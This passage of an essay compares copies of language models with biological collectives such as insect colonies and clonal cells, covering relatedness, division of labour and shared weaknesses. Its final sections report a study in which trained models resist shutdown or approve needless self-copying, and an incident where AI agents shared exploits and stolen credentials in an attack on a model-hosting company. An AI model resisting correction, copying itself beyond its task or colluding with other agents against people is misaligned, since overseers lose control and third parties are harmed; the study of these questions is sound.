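Each copy of a language model can usually run without the others, so in this respect copies are more like aphids than like the cells of an animal. A division of labour may make them depend on one another during a project, but they can go back to working alone afterwards.

### Like and unlike founders

Organisms have also formed from unlike members. As Bourke explains, the biologist David Queller distinguished fraternal transitions, in which related individuals join, from egalitarian ones, in which the partners are unrelated. Multicellular bodies and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions. The complex cells of animals and plants arose through an egalitarian one, when one single-celled organism engulfed another and the two became permanent partners. Descendants of the engulfed organism are the mitochondria that supply these cells with energy.

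Relatives have similar interests from the start, but West and colleagues expect them to develop a division of labour only after they have formed a group. Members of different species may already have different abilities when they join a group, but something has to align their interests.

Inheritance can align the interests of a host and its microbes. If a microbe passes only from a host to the host's offspring, it can spread only by helping the host reproduce. Hosts can also reward or punish their partners. Some squid, for example, eliminate resident bacteria that fail to glow. West and colleagues doubt that such sanctions suppress conflict enough to turn the partners into a single organism.

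A same-model team resembles the start of a fraternal transition, and a mixed-model team the start of an egalitarian one. The complex cell had unrelated founders, but it became highly integrated because each came to depend on the other's success. The biological evidence therefore doesn't imply that only copies can become unified.

### Shared weights and shared interests

In biology, relatedness aligns interests because an individual that helps a relative also helps spread its own genes. The same thing happens in simulated robots whose control programs evolve. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, researchers paired each robot either with a clone or with a random member of a population of 100. They ran each version ten times for 500 generations. Robots paired with clones evolved to help their partners often, while those paired with random partners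 hardly ever helped and even avoided it.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that altruism in groups of simulated foraging robots depended on relatedness, cost and benefit, as the rule predicts. In the task, which *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes, robots scored by moving small objects, which one robot could push, or large ones, which needed several. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small objects, which was best for their own scores, while related robots evolved to push the large ones together, even though this somewhat lowered their own scores. When there were only large objects to move, robots also learned to cooperate.

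For most agents trained by reinforcement learning, however, the researcher decides what each one gains from its partner's success. When both players receive the team's full score, as in Hanabi and Overcooked, every pair behaves as if *r* were 1, whether the partners are copies or strangers. Low cross-play scores in these games are therefore not evidence that copies have more closely aligned interests.

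Copies can have completely opposed aims. A chess program that learns by self-play trains against a copy of itself. The two copies share all their weights, but each is rewarded for beating the other. Copies of a language model can be in a similar position when they represent different people.

Some copies do cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the arithmetic resembles Hamilton's rule. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains 2, so the rule favours cooperation when *r* is above ½, the same threshold that Kundu and colleagues derived for similarity between players. But the models they tested were mostly predicting their partner's choice rather than valuing its payoff. Such cooperation may disappear when a copy has reason to think that its partner's prompt will lead the partner to choose differently.

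Developers can also give a common aim to agents that differ from one another. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin et al., 2024) describes systems in which designers align the agents' incentives by hand, and others in which a higher-level agent learns to set the incentives of selfish agents. The paper cautions that hand-aligned teams tend to be brittle and to cope poorly with new situations. It also notes that more intelligent members may be more useful to a group but harder to control, and that the parts of an organism have often become simpler after a major evolutionary transition.

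In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009), Waibel, Keller and Floreano tested likeness and shared reward separately. They evolved teams of simulated robots with either identical or different control programs, and selected the programs by either individual or team performance. The best of the four combinations depended on how much cooperation the foraging task required. Identical teams were therefore not best for every task, even in a setting where likeness can align members' interests.

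### How identical cells take different roles

The cells of a body have nearly the same genes but do different jobs. Like identical agents, they need something to distinguish them. In chains of cyanobacteria, for example, some cells stop reproducing and convert nitrogen into a form the others can use. Cells take on this role when their neighbours are not supplying enough nitrogen, which spaces the specialists at regular intervals along the chain.

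In *Salmonella* infections, random chemical fluctuations inside each cell determine whether it sacrifices itself to trigger inflammation that kills competing bacteria.

Cooper, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of mechanisms to produce phenotypic heterogeneity in microorganisms*, modelled when signals are worth their cost. In a clonal group of *n* cells, *k* are sterile helpers and the rest reproduce. Each reproducing cell has

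$$m+h\frac{k}{n}$$

offspring, where *m* is the number it would have without help and *h* measures how much the helpers can add. With too few helpers, the reproducing cells get little help, and with too many, few cells reproduce. Signals allow the group to have exactly the best number of helpers. If each cell chooses independently, the group often has too many or too few. Signalling is the better method if the extra share of the group's output that it uses up, γ, satisfies

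$$\gamma<\frac{h-m}{n(h+m)}$$

When cells cannot reproduce without help, *m* is 0 and the limit is 1/*n*, so signals should be worth up to half the output of a pair of cells. Without signals, the two cells take different roles only half the time, which is the same limit that applies to two identical AI agents. For 100 cells, the limit is 1% of output, because the proportion of helpers in a large group stays close to its average even without signals.

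Assigning roles by chance works well in large groups when only the proportion of workers in each role matters. If every job needs exactly one worker, chance becomes less reliable as the group grows. Numbering AI agents in their prompts takes almost no effort, so this model implies that copies that need to split roles should nearly always use such signals.

Taking on roles at random can also remove the reason to specialise. In some of the cell groups modelled in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, specialisation could evolve only if cells had information about their position or some other way to coordinate. When cells took on roles at random, it evolved only if a cell became increasingly productive as it put more effort into one task.

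Relatedness affects whether cells can rely on each other's signals. A cell that would gain by cheating might send a false signal or ignore a true one. West and colleagues report that, in experiments with bacteria, signalling was favoured when relatedness was high and disfavoured when it was low. *Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms* (Liu, West and Cooper, 2021) presents models in which coordinated division of labour became less likely to be favoured as relatedness fell. A common reward could make signals between AI agents reliable in the same way, whether or not the agents are copies.

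### Shared weaknesses

Genetic likeness can also make a population more vulnerable, because a parasite that can infect one member may be able to infect them all. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies of this effect. In experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 50% in crops and about 20% in other hosts. The effect may be larger in crops because resistance often depends on a single gene and researchers can choose which varieties to mix. In one example they cite, farmers who mixed varieties of rice halved the damage from a fungal disease and no longer needed fungicides.

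Studies of natural populations found no consistent relationship between diversity and infection. One possible reason is that parasites may themselves increase diversity, because they adapt to the most common hosts and so give rare types an advantage.

Uniformity also makes outcomes less predictable. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (2026) argues that when hosts and parasites are both genetically uniform, parasite success varies greatly, because either most hosts are susceptible or most are resistant. Similarly, copies answering the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

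Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one instance of a model becomes misaligned in some context, other instances are likely to do so too. Mixing different models may protect against this less well than mixing crop varieties protects against disease, because models from different companies already share many errors. Farmers can also choose rice varieties for known differences in resistance, whereas developers often don't know where two models' weaknesses differ.

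### Whether models identify with their copies

Shulman's superorganisms require members that accept deletion because a copy will carry on. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether language models have this attitude and whether training can produce it. They trained separate versions of five open-weight models, each to describe itself as one of five things: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short exchanges that stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but expressed no wishes or value judgements.

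The researchers then asked the models whether an identical deployment (another running system with the same weights, context, goal and preferences) was "me". They also asked the models to approve or reject a plan to shut them down, delete their weights and give their work to a substitute. The table shows averages over the five models.

| What the model was trained to identify with | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
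|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models trained to identify with their weights usually accepted deletion if the same weights would continue elsewhere, but rarely if an unrelated system would take over. This is close to the attitude that Shulman's argument requires. Models without this training almost never regarded an identical deployment as themselves, and they accepted replacement by an unrelated system slightly more often than by an identical one.

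Models trained to identify with their running process rejected even an identical substitute 89% of the time. Copies with this self-description would share all their weights, yet each would usually object to being replaced by another. Acceptance was highest among models trained to identify with their goal, a self-description that counts any system with the same goal as the same self. That could in principle include a different model, but Hao and Ho tested recognition only with identical deployments.

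Some of the training also made models more willing to copy themselves. When a proposed copy would not benefit the task, models approved it 15% of the time without the added training and 42% to 53% of the time when trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences. Shulman expected superorganisms to limit their own copying so that they could earn more from it. These results suggest identifying with copies does not by itself lead models to limit copying.

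The models chose between options in written scenarios, so their answers may not predict what they would do in practice. The researchers also trained each version with only one seed. Still, the answers shifted in a similar direction across five models from different developers, and a fairly small amount of training changed them greatly.

Context might also change a model's sense of identity, though the evidence is weaker. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* (2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI agents shared exploits and stolen credentials through an improvised message board during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In published extracts of their reasoning and messages, the agents refer to "other agents", "peers", a "collective" and a "swarm". The post suggests that agents may have picked up a group identity from one another's messages, then spread it by writing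 in the same way. An agent that thought of itself as part of a swarm might also have been more willing to take on tasks for the group.

A commenter on the post proposed a simpler explanation that also fits the extracts. Agents may have helped others because they expected help in return. One agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the collective might still find a method the agent could use. This looks more like an exchange between separate agents than the behaviour of cells in a body. To distinguish the explanations, the post proposes checking the full transcripts to see whether collective language became more common over time, and whether the agents that used it were more likely to put the group's interests first.
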